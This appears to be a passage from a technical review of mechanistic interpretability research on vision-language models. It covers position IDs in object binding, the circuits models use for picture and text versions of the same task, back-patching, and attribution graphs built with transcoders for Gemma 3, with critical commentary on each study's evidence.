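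Position IDs also seem to appear in models that process sound. *Who Says What* (Jung, Jang and Chung, 2026) studied four audio-visual models using videos of animals that each say the name of a country. The models represented animals by their place on the screen and utterances by their order in time. Two of the four models belong to the Qwen family, so the study adds less independent evidence than four unrelated models would. The main analysis also used only correct answers, and the prompts had already given the other animals' countries.

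### When objects share colours and shapes

The position IDs could explain why VLMs make more binding errors when objects resemble each other. To find the position of "a red square", the model has to match those words to the picture, and a red circle partly matches too. For example, if the left is +1 and the right is −1, and the retrieval heads give a red square on the left a weight of 0.9 and a blue circle on the right a weight of 0.1, they return a position of 0.8. If the circle is red instead, the weights might be 0.6 and 0.4, and the heads would return 0.2, which is much harder to distinguish from the middle.

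The measurements agree with this account. When objects in a picture shared features, position was less distinct in the hidden states, both at the caption's words and at the last word. The 2025 version did not settle on a cause, but the 2026 version names interference during ID retrieval as the cause.

To test whether weak position signals cause errors, the researchers averaged activations from pictures with distinct objects and patched these averages into runs on pictures with similar objects, matching the position of the missing object. They replaced the last word's hidden state at layer 18 in Qwen2-VL and the outputs of the ID selection heads in the other models.

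| Model | Distinct objects (%) | Similar objects (%) | Similar objects, patched (%) | Share of gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 9 objects | 99 | 89 | 94 | 50 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 objects | 79 | 59 | 70 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 29 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 31 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3 | 27.5 | 32.1 | 11 |

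So weak position signals cause some of the errors. The 2026 version goes further, saying that binding errors "can be traced directly" to failures in these mechanisms, but patching leaves 45% to 89% of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may come from poor patches, since LLaVA-1.5-7B often fails on distinct objects too, so it provides a less reliable signal to copy. Patching also isn't a practical remedy, because the researcher must know where the correct object is to choose the patch.

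Assouel and colleagues also tested counting in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, using a prompt that asked the model to list the objects before giving the total. Zeroing the 250 highest-scoring of its 2,560 heads reduced accuracy to 0%, while zeroing the 500 lowest-scoring heads left it near 70%. The high-scoring heads matter for this task, but zeroing a tenth of all heads could do other damage, and the low-scoring heads are a weak control.

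### Order information from the vision encoder

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) traces the position IDs at the last word mainly to the vision encoder. The paper tests two sizes of Qwen2-VL, as well as Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4b and Pixtral-12B. In the simplest setting, the image shows three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model must name the colour of the square on a given side of the middle one.

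Patching the last word of the prompt gave nearly the same result for Qwen2-VL-7B as before. The patches came from a second run, which had different colours in the picture and asked about a different side. Patches in layers 20 to 22 made the model name the colour on that side of the original picture. From layer 23 on, they made it name the colour from the second picture.

The researchers then trained probes on the visual tokens as they enter the language model, to predict whether a token's object came first, second or third. The probes were nearly perfect on new pictures. They had been trained only on tokens from the squares, but they also predicted an order for background tokens, in strips aligned with the squares.

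To test whether the model uses the strips, Cui and colleagues swapped the left and right strips for those of a second picture. They chose that picture so that each square kept its colour and only the order information changed. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer switched to the square on the opposite side, even when they patched the tokens at the input to the language model. Patching only the squares' tokens did not reliably switch the answer.

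This shows that the background carries useful order information, but not how much each background token contributes. For Qwen2-VL, the picture is 12 by 12 tokens and each strip is four tokens wide. If the strips run the full length of the picture, two of them cover 96 of the 144 tokens, while two squares cover eight.

The language model can also determine the squares' order itself. Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty background. This reduced Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 100% to 60%, where chance is 33%. Exchanging the squares' tokens then did switch the answer, in layers 11 to 20. The language model presumably still gets each token's position from its own position encoding, which they call a backup for the encoder's stronger signal. However, the drop to 60% may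 overstate the encoder's contribution, because three squares whose tokens all indicate the middle of the picture are unlike anything in training.

Pixtral is an exception. Exchanging the strips affected its answers only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers where its language model built an order by itself. It also answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly, perhaps because it lacks a strong signal from the encoder.

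The two accounts are mostly compatible. Assouel and colleagues describe how the language model uses an object's position, and Cui and colleagues describe where that information comes from. They differ on whether an object's own patches are enough. Editing only those patches redirected the model in the key swap but not reliably in the token exchange. This may be because the key swap changes exactly what the feature retrieval heads match against, in all the layers where they operate, whereas the token exchange replaces the patches' whole state at one layer and leaves the background with the original order. Running both interventions on the same pictures would test this explanation.

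### Adding order information to photographs

Cui and colleagues then tested the encoder's signal on COCO photographs, with questions such as "Is the dog to the left or to the right of the newspaper?" They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would score 25%. They added the probes' directions to every visual token.

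With the best strength for each photograph, the probe directions corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's failures and 40.2% of Gemma-3-4b's, while random directions corrected 13.1% and 9.6%. These figures are upper bounds, because choosing the best strength for each photograph requires knowing the right answer. When the researchers chose one strength on some of the failures and tested it on the rest, the probe directions corrected 22% to 38%. For Gemma's left-right questions, they corrected nine of 41 failures, barely more than the seven that random directions corrected.

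It isn't clear why the method works. As written, the formula adds the same vector to every token, so it doesn't directly change the differences between the left and right of the picture, though it may change how later layers process them. The results on photographs are therefore stronger evidence that these directions matter than that the method works by amplifying order.

### Vectors that stand for a relation

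To answer a question about a relation, such as what is above an apple, a model has to find the apple and then apply "above". In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2026), Fu, Goldberg and colleagues looked for a vector that represents the relation itself in OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B.

Their prompts never name the relation. The model sees four example pictures, each with a pair of object names such as "Q: apple. A: hat", where the second object is always above the first. It then has to name the object above a new one in a fifth picture. For each attention head, the researchers averaged the output at the last word over many prompts with the same relation. They put this average into runs whose examples followed no consistent relation, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. A few heads in the middle layers had most of the effect. The function vector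 $\mathbf{v}_t$ for relation $t$ is the sum of the average outputs of the top ten heads, $\mathcal{A}_t$:

$$\mathbf{v}_t=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}_t}\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t},\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{v}_t,$$

where $\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$. The second equation adds the vector to the hidden state at the last word of a prompt without examples.

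On synthetic pictures with held-out objects, Qwen3-VL scored 21.3% with four examples and 23.3% with the function vector in place of the examples. Training the vector further on 1,000 questions, with the model's weights frozen, raised the score to 72.2%. The corresponding scores for OpenFlamingo were 9.4%, 11% and 13.6%.

The jump to 72.2% is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of what the original vector contained, because most of the gain came from training, which can add information that the heads didn't supply. A prompt without examples also gives the model no way to know which relation to use, so the trained vector partly acts as an instruction such as "name the object above". A prompt that states the relation in words would be a fairer comparison.

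Fu and colleagues also combined vectors to represent relations outside the training set, such as "above right". They used one example pair to set the weights. If adding $\mathbf{v}_t$ alone gives the example's correct answer the probability $p_t$, the composite vector is

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{composite}}=\frac{\sum_t p_t\,\mathbf{v}_t}{\sum_t p_t}.$$

If the vectors for "above" and "right of" each give the example's answer a probability of 0.4, and those for "below" and "left of" each give it 0.1, the composite consists mostly of the first two. On diagonal relations, Qwen3-VL answered 45.1% of questions correctly with composites, compared with 28.7% with four ordinary examples. This suggests that the model can use a sum of two directions as a new relation, though it still fails more than half the time. The vectors might change which position ID the later heads look up, but these results don't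 establish that.

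## Picture and text versions of the same task in three open models

VLMs often answer a question about a picture less accurately than the same question about a text with the same information. To find out why, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compares the circuits that Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B use for the picture and text versions.

Each of the five tasks has a text version and a picture version. For counting, the model has to count the objects of one kind in a list of seven objects or in a generated picture of such objects. For arithmetic, it has to solve a calculation given as text or drawn in black on a white background. For ordering, it has to name the colour of an object in a given position, such as the third of four from the left. For factual recall, it gets the name or a photograph of a person or landmark and has to supply a fact,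 such as an athlete's sport. For sentiment, it has to classify a scene as happy, sad or neutral.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with text first and pictures second.

| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.3 / 70.9 | 99.2 / 67.6 | 86.8 / 74.2 | 73.5 / 68.1 | 97.4 / 92.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.3 / 66.1 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 98.3 / 69.7 |
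| Gemma-3-12B | 89.3 / 73.4 | 99.0 / 87.5 | 76.1 / 46.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 | 98.7 / 92.6 |

The models did better with text than with pictures in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and both exceptions were from Pixtral. The two versions aren't equally hard, though. In the ordering task, the text lists the colours from left to right, so the model only has to pick the third one, whereas with a picture it must find the objects first.

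### Scoring millions of components

Nikankin and colleagues define a component as one attention head or one MLP neuron at one position in the prompt. With a 20-token prompt, a model with 28 layers and 10,000 MLP neurons per layer would have 5.6 million neuron components, and a picture adds hundreds of positions. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes it as a linear approximation to activation patching. It multiplies the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one activation changes slightly, by the difference between that activation's values on two prompts. One backward pass produces all the gradients together, so Syed, Rager and Conmy needed only that and two forward passes in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

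The estimate can be badly wrong when the output doesn't change in a straight line. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two kinds of failure that can make the method miss important components. Nikankin and colleagues used a variant with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

$$E_u=\big|\Delta_u\,\bar g_u\big|,\qquad \bar g_u=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left.\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial a_u}\right|_{x_i},\qquad x_i=e'+\frac{i}{5}(e-e').$$

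The score $E_u$ of component $u$ compares the original prompt with a counterfactual prompt, which comes from the same task but has a different answer. $\Delta_u$ is the component's activation on the counterfactual minus its activation on the original, and $\bar g_u$ is the average gradient. The points $x_i$ go from the counterfactual's input embeddings, $e'$, to the original's, $e$. LD is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual answer.

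Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the counterfactual, and its gradients at the five points are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The last point is the original prompt, so the gradient there alone would give a score of zero. The average gradient is 0.4, which gives a score of |(0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4| = 0.6.

Because the formula takes the absolute value, a component that pushes against the right answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

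### How much of the task a circuit preserves

The researchers ranked the components by score and built circuits of increasing size from the top of the list. To test a circuit, they ran the model on new prompts and replaced every activation outside the circuit with its value on a counterfactual prompt. They followed the procedure of Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The faithfulness of circuit $c$ is

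$$F(c)=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_c-\mathrm{LD}_0}{\mathrm{LD}-\mathrm{LD}_0},$$

averaged over prompts, where $\mathrm{LD}$ is the logit difference in the intact model, $\mathrm{LD}_c$ is the difference with only the circuit left intact, and $\mathrm{LD}_0$ is the difference with every component replaced.

In an invented example, a picture shows three bananas and its counterfactual shows two. The logit of "3" minus the logit of "2" is +5 in the intact model, −3 when everything is replaced, and +3.6 when everything except the circuit is replaced. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.6 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.825.

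For each model and task, Nikankin and colleagues kept the smallest circuit they found with faithfulness above 80%. They report that these circuits contained an average of 7% of the components for text and 15% for pictures, but the sizes in their table average about 5% and 13%. They expected the picture circuits to be larger, since a picture takes up more positions. Eight of the 30 circuits contained exactly 20% of the components, three of them with faithfulness above 92%, so smaller circuits might have been enough in those cases.

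### Choosing the second picture

The scores and the faithfulness both depend on the counterfactual. For text, the counterfactual is another prompt from the same task, which differs by a few words. For factual recall from pictures, it is a second photograph with a different person, clothes and background, so the circuit may include components that carry these differences as well as the ones needed for the answer. Only the digits change in the arithmetic task, which had the smallest picture circuits in all three models (3%, 7% and 5%). This is consistent with that explanation, but arithmetic also needs fewer components than most of the other tasks when they are given as text.

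Rudman, in *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, attributes the slow progress of causal work on multimodal models to a shortage of good ways to corrupt an image. The corruption method also matters in language models. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) examines how it affects patching results.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) introduced NOTICE, the method behind the semantic image pairs mentioned earlier, in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* They took pairs from existing labelled datasets, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass, and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and the older VLM BLIP to choose between two answers. Patching with these pairs identified MLPs in the middle layers as important, while patching with random noise on the image identified only the last layers. Pairs made by repainting part of a photograph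 with Stable Diffusion gave much the same results as the labelled pairs.

They prefer the pairs partly because the results resemble those from corrupting text and from earlier work on language models. This is reasonable but indirect evidence, since nobody has independently established which layers matter in BLIP. The two photographs in a pair can also have different backgrounds, so they may differ in more than the intended way.

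Using NOTICE, Golovanevsky and colleagues also found that some heads in BLIP link a word to the matching part of the picture, and concluded that LLaVA's heads do not. However, they inspected only the LLaVA heads that mattered under both image and text corruption. Another 12 mattered only under image corruption, and those are the first place to look for such a link.

Studies of other questions use different designs. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) flips photographs horizontally, which turns "left" into "right" and keeps everything else in the scene. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts with a degraded copy of a photograph and restores the clean values of a few image tokens at a time until the model gives the original answer again.

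### Separate components, partly the same job

Nikankin and colleagues divided each circuit into three parts: the data part covers the picture or the text that describes it, the query part covers the question, and the answer part covers the last position of the prompt. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, then rescaled it so that two random circuits of the same sizes score 0 and identical circuits score 1.

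For example, two circuits of 100 components that share 30 have an overlap of 30/170, or about 0.176. If random circuits would score 0.05, the rescaled value is (0.176 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 0.13.

The rescaled overlap was close to zero for the data part, 12% for the query part and 38% for the answer part. Image patches have no matching words in the text version, so for the data part the researchers compared only which heads and neurons appeared, regardless of position. The 12% for the query part is more surprising because the question is almost the same in both versions. It may understate the real overlap, since attribution scores are estimates and even two circuits found for the same text task on different prompts might not match perfectly.

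Different components can still perform the same function, so the researchers tested whether parts of the two circuits were interchangeable. They replaced the query, data or answer part of the text circuit with the matching part of the picture circuit and ran text prompts, then did the reverse with pictures. They compared the faithfulness of each mixed circuit with that of the original circuit and that of a circuit with random components in the replaced part. Exchanging the query or answer parts made little difference, but exchanging the data parts reduced faithfulness to the level of random components.

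The test supports the claim that the query and answer components from either version are enough for both versions, which is slightly weaker than the researchers' claim that they are functionally equivalent. A mechanism can be enough for a task without being the one the model normally uses, as Salazar and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL-4B. They replaced the hidden states of the question's words with those from a run on a different picture. When the task was to name an object in a photograph, 97% of the answers still followed the original picture, so the model was reading the image tokens directly. When the task was to identify the relation between two objects, 91% followed the replacement states. But when they cut the direct route from the image tokens, the model could still name objects through the question's words. A study that only removes connections could therefore mistake this fallback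 for the normal route.

### Feeding later states into earlier layers

If the two versions differ mainly in the data part, that part may also cause the accuracy gap. Nikankin and colleagues compared each visual token with the tokens of the matching text at the same layer and kept the highest cosine similarity. The average of these highest values rose slowly through the layers. They suggest that visual tokens become similar to text only after information from them has moved to later positions.

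Back-patching is meant to correct this. The researchers run the model on the picture once and save the visual tokens' states at one, three or five neighbouring layers. They then run it again with the same weights, replacing the states at earlier layers with the saved ones.

Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 points on average, about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. Pixtral's gain of 17.8 points on sentiment raised that average, and the other fourteen results averaged about 3.7 points. No model gained more than 2.4 points on factual recall.

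These gains also come from the most accurate of many pairs of source and destination layers that the researchers tried for each model and task. The best pair for counting was layer 20 into layer 15 in Qwen2-VL and layer 36 into layer 5 in Gemma. If back-patching had no effect and each measured change had a random error of one point, the best of 500 independent settings would still show a gain of about three points. The inflation is probably smaller here because neighbouring layers give similar results. Even so, a fair estimate would choose the layers on some prompts and measure the gain on others. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the gains were 3.2 to 4.6 points, again with a search over settings.

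The second run also gives the visual tokens extra computation, which might help by itself. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues also back-patched the text prompts. The gain was smaller than for pictures in about 79% of cases. This is weaker evidence for their explanation than it seems, because text accuracy often has little room to improve. Qwen2-VL already scores 99.2% on arithmetic in text, so its gain there can't exceed 0.8 points, while its picture score could rise by up to 32. Repeating the back-patching lowered accuracy in all but one combination of model and task, which is better evidence that extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

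Other results make it less clear that visual tokens lag behind text. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input already resemble words as represented in the middle layers. The early layers also seem to do little for visual tokens. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) reports that removing the image features from the first six layers left average performance above 90% of normal, whereas removing a few early layers ruined performance on text tasks. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that the visual tokens' computations can often be replaced with fixed averages in early and late layers without much loss, but not in middle layers.

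Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, go further and conclude that visual tokens hardly change in PaliGemma, a small VLM from Google. They copied the tokens' early states into the last three layers and saw almost no effect on the output. That is weak evidence, since the model may have already extracted the relevant image information by then. But if the middle layers do most of the useful processing of visual tokens, back-patching may help by sending them through those layers twice.

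Back-patching did worse in an independent test. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) used questions that three LLaVA models got wrong and their original language models got right. Back-patching between fixed layers recovered 13% of the difference. Copying early MLP outputs from the original language model into the VLM recovered 35% when they went into a chosen place and 16% when they went into a random one. The random version is a demanding comparison because it also supplies information about the person or object in question. Still, 13% is a small recovery, consistent with the small gains on factual recall.

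Venhoff and colleagues also found that Gemma-3-12B uses the same sublayers to recall facts from a picture and from a name. The two versions can still have nearly separate circuits, because one MLP sublayer contains thousands of neurons and each version can use different ones. After Venhoff and colleagues discarded every question where Gemma failed to identify what was in the picture, it scored 40% with either format. Much of Gemma's 14-point gap in factual recall may therefore come from failing to recognise the person or landmark.

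### Whether multimodal models have circuits

Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, claims that there is "no analog to 'circuits' in multimodal models" and gives three reasons. The parts of such a model can be as different as a convolutional network and a transformer, so they have no common unit. The layers that combine the inputs mix them so thoroughly that changing one has unpredictable effects on the rest. Finally, one input influences another through distributed pathways that don't divide into modules.

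The claim is more serious as a claim about explanation than as one about performance. A circuit helps someone understand a model only if its parts have separate functions and changing one part has a predictable result. If a picture influences the answer through small contributions from components throughout the model, the top 20% of those components form a smaller model that is just as hard to understand. If the claim only means that no subset of components preserves the model's performance, it is easy to refute, because the whole model counts as a subset.

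The evidence from adapter-based VLMs contradicts him on several points. The language model applies the same heads and neurons to visual tokens and words, so the two share units. Some of the circuits were small, containing 1% to 10% of the components in every Qwen2-VL task. Swapping query and answer parts worked in both directions, which is hard to explain without some modularity. Swapping position information in Qwen2-VL's keys showed that changes can also have predictable effects.

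His objection is stronger for the data part. Nikankin and colleagues showed that this part differs between pictures and text, but they didn't show what its components compute, and their circuits leave out the vision encoder. They also list heads and neurons without explaining what each one represents. Attribution graphs built from transcoders are meant to provide that explanation.

The five tasks also avoid the situation that worries Agarwal most, such as a model that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and a doctor's notes but may rely entirely on the word "cough". Each of Nikankin and colleagues' prompts puts all the evidence in either the picture or the text, so their circuits can't show how much a model relies on each when it has both.

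*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) comes closer. It uses pictures that contradict what is typical in a model's training data, such as an object in an unusual colour. Patching only the last position, the usual method in language models, didn't work because the visual information was spread over many image tokens. Replacing the hidden states at every position changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the one shown in the picture to the typical one. Replacing them only at the text positions changed at most 2%. This supports Agarwal's description of the pathways as distributed, at least across positions, but the intervention had a consistent effect, which came almost entirely from the image tokens.

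## Attribution graphs for image questions in Gemma 3

The nodes in an attribution graph are features that a person can label, unlike the unlabelled heads and neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' circuits. The edges show how much each feature raised or lowered the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method for language models at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and Yang, Xiong and colleagues applied it to Gemma-3-4B in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026).

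### Deriving the graph

A transformer has three kinds of nonlinear operation: the MLPs, the softmax that produces attention weights, and the normalisation that rescales vectors. The method makes all three easy to handle, but only for one input at a time.

First, a transcoder replaces each MLP. Its output isn't quite right, so the researcher runs the original model on the input, records the error

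$$\varepsilon(x)=\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x),$$

and adds it back as a constant. Next, the researcher fixes every attention weight and normalisation factor at its value for this input. Attention then only multiplies vectors by known numbers and adds them up. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a local replacement model. It gives exactly the same output as the original on this input, but the error terms guarantee that, so the match says nothing about the quality of the transcoders.

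The only nonlinear step left is the one that determines whether each feature is active. Everything between one feature's output and a later feature's input is matrix multiplication, so the contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\mathbf{f}_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(s)\top}\,J_{s\to t}\,\mathbf{f}_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $\mathbf{f}_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(s)}$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream, and $\mathbf{f}_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)}$ is the pattern the target responds to. The matrix $J_{s\to t}$ sums all the routes from source to target, both directly along the residual stream and through attention heads with their fixed weights. The virtual weight is $w_{s\to t}$. The target's total input is the sum of the contributions from all earlier features, tokens and error terms, plus a constant.

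Suppose the picture shows Mars, the prompt is "This is the planet", and three features are active. The "reddish disc" feature is at an image token, and the "planet" and "Mars" features are at the last word. The numbers are invented, and the constant is zero.

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Contribution to "Mars" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reddish disc" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "Planet" | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
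| Error terms | | | −0.5 |
| Total | | | 2.7 |

The first virtual weight comes from an attention head. The disc feature adds (1, 0.5) at the image token, and the head copies half of that, (0.5, 0.25), to the last word. The "Mars" feature responds to the pattern (2, 0), so the virtual weight is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1. If the "Mars" feature adds 2 to the logit of "Mars" per unit of activation, its activation of 2.7 adds 5.4.

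The graph also predicts that without the disc feature, the input to "Mars" would be 0.7 and its effect on the logit 1.4. The original model might respond differently, because removing the feature could change where later heads attend and how large the errors are. A graph is therefore a hypothesis, which can be tested by changing features in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in a language model, their graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change but much worse many layers later.

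A complete graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it. They take the absolute values of each node's inputs and rescale them to sum to 1, which in the example gives 54% for the disc, 32% for "planet" and 14% for the errors. Multiplying these shares along a path to the output gives the path's strength, and summing over all paths gives the node's influence. If $\hat A$ is the matrix of shares, the influence matrix is

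$$B=\hat A+\hat A^2+\hat A^3+\cdots=(I-\hat A)^{-1}-I.$$

The researchers keep the most influential nodes and discard the rest.

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what a head copied but not why it attended there. If a language model completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". The same limitation applies to images. In Qwen2-VL, exchanging position information in the keys made heads copy the colour of the wrong object. An attribution graph would show that the wrong colour was copied, but not that the exchange caused it.

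### Building graphs for Gemma-3-4B

Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the 34 layers in Gemma 3's language model. They used 144,000 passages of text, 144,000 captioned ImageNet images, and 72,000 questions about images from a collection of 50 datasets. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs. In the main configuration, each transcoder has 163,840 features, and at most 48 can be active at one position.

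In every layer, transcoders trained on text and pictures explained more of the variance than those trained on text alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that visual features make the model's representations more explainable. However, they tested each set of transcoders on the type of data it was trained on, so image tokens may just be easier to reconstruct. That would fit their remark that most pictures aren't complex enough for all 256 visual tokens to activate distinct features.

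They computed the graphs by extending a library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released for language models in *Circuit-Tracer*. Gemma's image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so information can also flow from later patches to earlier ones. The program analyzes up to 7,500 features, then keeps enough nodes to cover 80% of the influence and enough edges to cover 98%. A graph for a simple picture question takes about 20 minutes on one H100. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports times between a few seconds and a minute or two for text-only prompts, with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

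Labelling the features in a graph takes far more computation than computing the graph. A pruned graph usually has under 2,000 features, and finding the pictures and passages that activate about 1,000 of them takes 20 H100-hours. People then use these examples to name the features, group similar ones into a single node and add up the edges between groups. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes automatic grouping for text prompts, but Yang and colleagues consider human annotation more accurate.

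A feature that fires on an image token is harder to label than one that fires on a word, because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches. The researchers estimated which part of the image a token represents by combining attention maps from only the most focused heads in the encoder's last layers. They acknowledge that these maps sometimes miss the relevant region.

Adding 30 otter photographs to the examples made the features for a picture of a sea otter easier to interpret. It also makes labeling mistakes more likely, because a feature for wet fur would now have otters among its strongest examples, and a person could easily label it "otter".

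### Mars, pictured sums and the sixth finger

In their clearest intervention, Yang and colleagues gave the model pictures of Mars and Earth with the prompt "This is the planet". For the Mars picture, they then suppressed the middle-layer features for Mars's appearance and activated the ones they had found for Earth. To change a feature from $z$ to $v$, they added $(v-z)$ times its decoder vector to the residual stream. Later features and the final answer changed to Earth-related ones, so the chosen features can determine which planet the model names. The change in the later features is also some evidence for the graph's edges.

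The Mars graph also contained features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture showed neither. Yang and colleagues attribute this to purely visual associations, independent of meaning, but that doesn't follow. Although the prompt didn't mention spacecraft, the language model was trained on text about planets and spacecraft, and its weights could link them for that reason. The sea otter example is better evidence of visual similarity, because a sea lion feature was active even before the model had produced the word "sea". But sea lions and sea otters also appear in similar contexts in text.

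To study arithmetic, the researchers used a picture of an incomplete sum such as 1 + 2. They found a feature in early layers for numerals between 0 and 5. They also found one for groups of three objects and another that responded to charts, roughly around the 3 on the axis. In the main text, they write that the model "appears to compute partially within visual space", but in the appendix they suggest that a group of features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers does the addition in semantic space.

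The graph can't show whether a visual feature for "3" helps produce the answer or becomes active because the model has already worked it out. Yang and colleagues say they find these cases difficult to distinguish. Ameisen and colleagues had much stronger evidence for addition in text. They recorded features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which showed exactly which sums activated each feature. They also tested the features by changing them. For 36 + 59, reversing the features for a final 6 changed only the last digit of the answer, from 95 to 98. Researchers could run the same experiment with drawn digits.

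In the third case, Gemma was shown a picture of a hand with six fingers and counted five. The logit for "6" was no higher than those for unrelated digits such as 7 and 1. In the graph, a feature that combines the look of a hand with the number five led directly to the answer "5", and the researchers found no feature for six objects. They had found a feature for three objects in the addition graph, so they lean towards the explanation that the vision encoder fails to represent the sixth finger properly.

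The path from "hand" to "5" is a good hypothesis about the error, and it would explain why a hand is a special case. The evidence that the encoder caused the error is much weaker. The graph starts at the visual tokens, after the encoder, and shows only active features that survived pruning. Information about the sixth finger could be in the error terms, or in a feature that narrowly missed the top 48. The transcoder may have learned no feature for six. Veikherman and colleagues studied errors in two other VLMs and found the evidence for the right answer in most of them. A probe trained to distinguish five-fingered from six-fingered hands in Gemma's visual tokens would be a more direct test.

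### Which conclusions hold

A more general weakness of the interventions is that Yang and colleagues ran them on a version of Gemma 3 with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so an edit that works there may work differently in the original model. They don't report how often the two versions give the same answer, or how much of each graph's influence comes from error terms. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, does compare its transcoders with the original model end to end.

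They also judged the results by inspection, and they report neither a success rate over many pictures nor a control that changes random features by the same amount. One Mars picture can show that an effect is possible, but not how often the method finds the right features. Because people selected and grouped the features by hand, a second team could draw a different circuit from the same graph.

The study shows that the method can run on a VLM and that some of the resulting features are recognisable. The planet features probably do carry the planet's identity, since the patch changed both later features and the answer. The claim that features combine visual and semantic content only from about layer 20 is less secure, because it depends on how people labelled the features, and numerals may converge earlier, according to the appendix. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens in many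 VLMs resemble words from the start, although a whole vector can resemble a word without any single feature responding to both pictures and text. Counting how often each feature fires on image tokens and on words would test the layer-20 claim without labels.

There is also some doubt about whether transcoder features are better units than neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which includes Gemma 3 4B among its models, calls many of them "neurons in disguise" in its subtitle. However, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on their measures of interpretability and graph quality. Graphs built from Gemma's own neurons would be a useful comparison for the case studies and would require no training.

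Finally, the vision encoder remains unexplained, because attention maps show where information may have come from but not what the encoder computed. Transcoders might help here too. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image encoder performed close to normally when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but worse when they replaced every layer at every token, so the early processing of patches is harder to imitate.

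### Grounding and hallucination in a second study

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* builds on this work with more measurements on the same model, Gemma 3 4B. Its transcoders have 40,960 features per layer, with 64 active at a time, and leave 4.9% of the variance unexplained. The researchers also trained SAEs on the MLP outputs, and these SAEs leave 4.8% unexplained.

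To measure grounding, which is how far a word in a caption depends on the relevant part of the picture, they scored every image patch for its effect on that word:

$$S=\sum_{\ell,i} f_i^{\ell}\,\big(\mathbf{d}_i^{\ell}\cdot\nabla_{h^{\ell}}\,y\big).$$

Here $f_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{d}_i^{\ell}$ is its decoder vector, and the gradient gives the effect of a small change in the MLP output $h^{\ell}$ on the word's logit $y$. They then removed the ten highest-scoring patches and measured the change in the word's probability. In their examples, patches chosen with transcoders matched the word better than those chosen with SAEs, and removing them lowered its probability more. They report no average over a test set.

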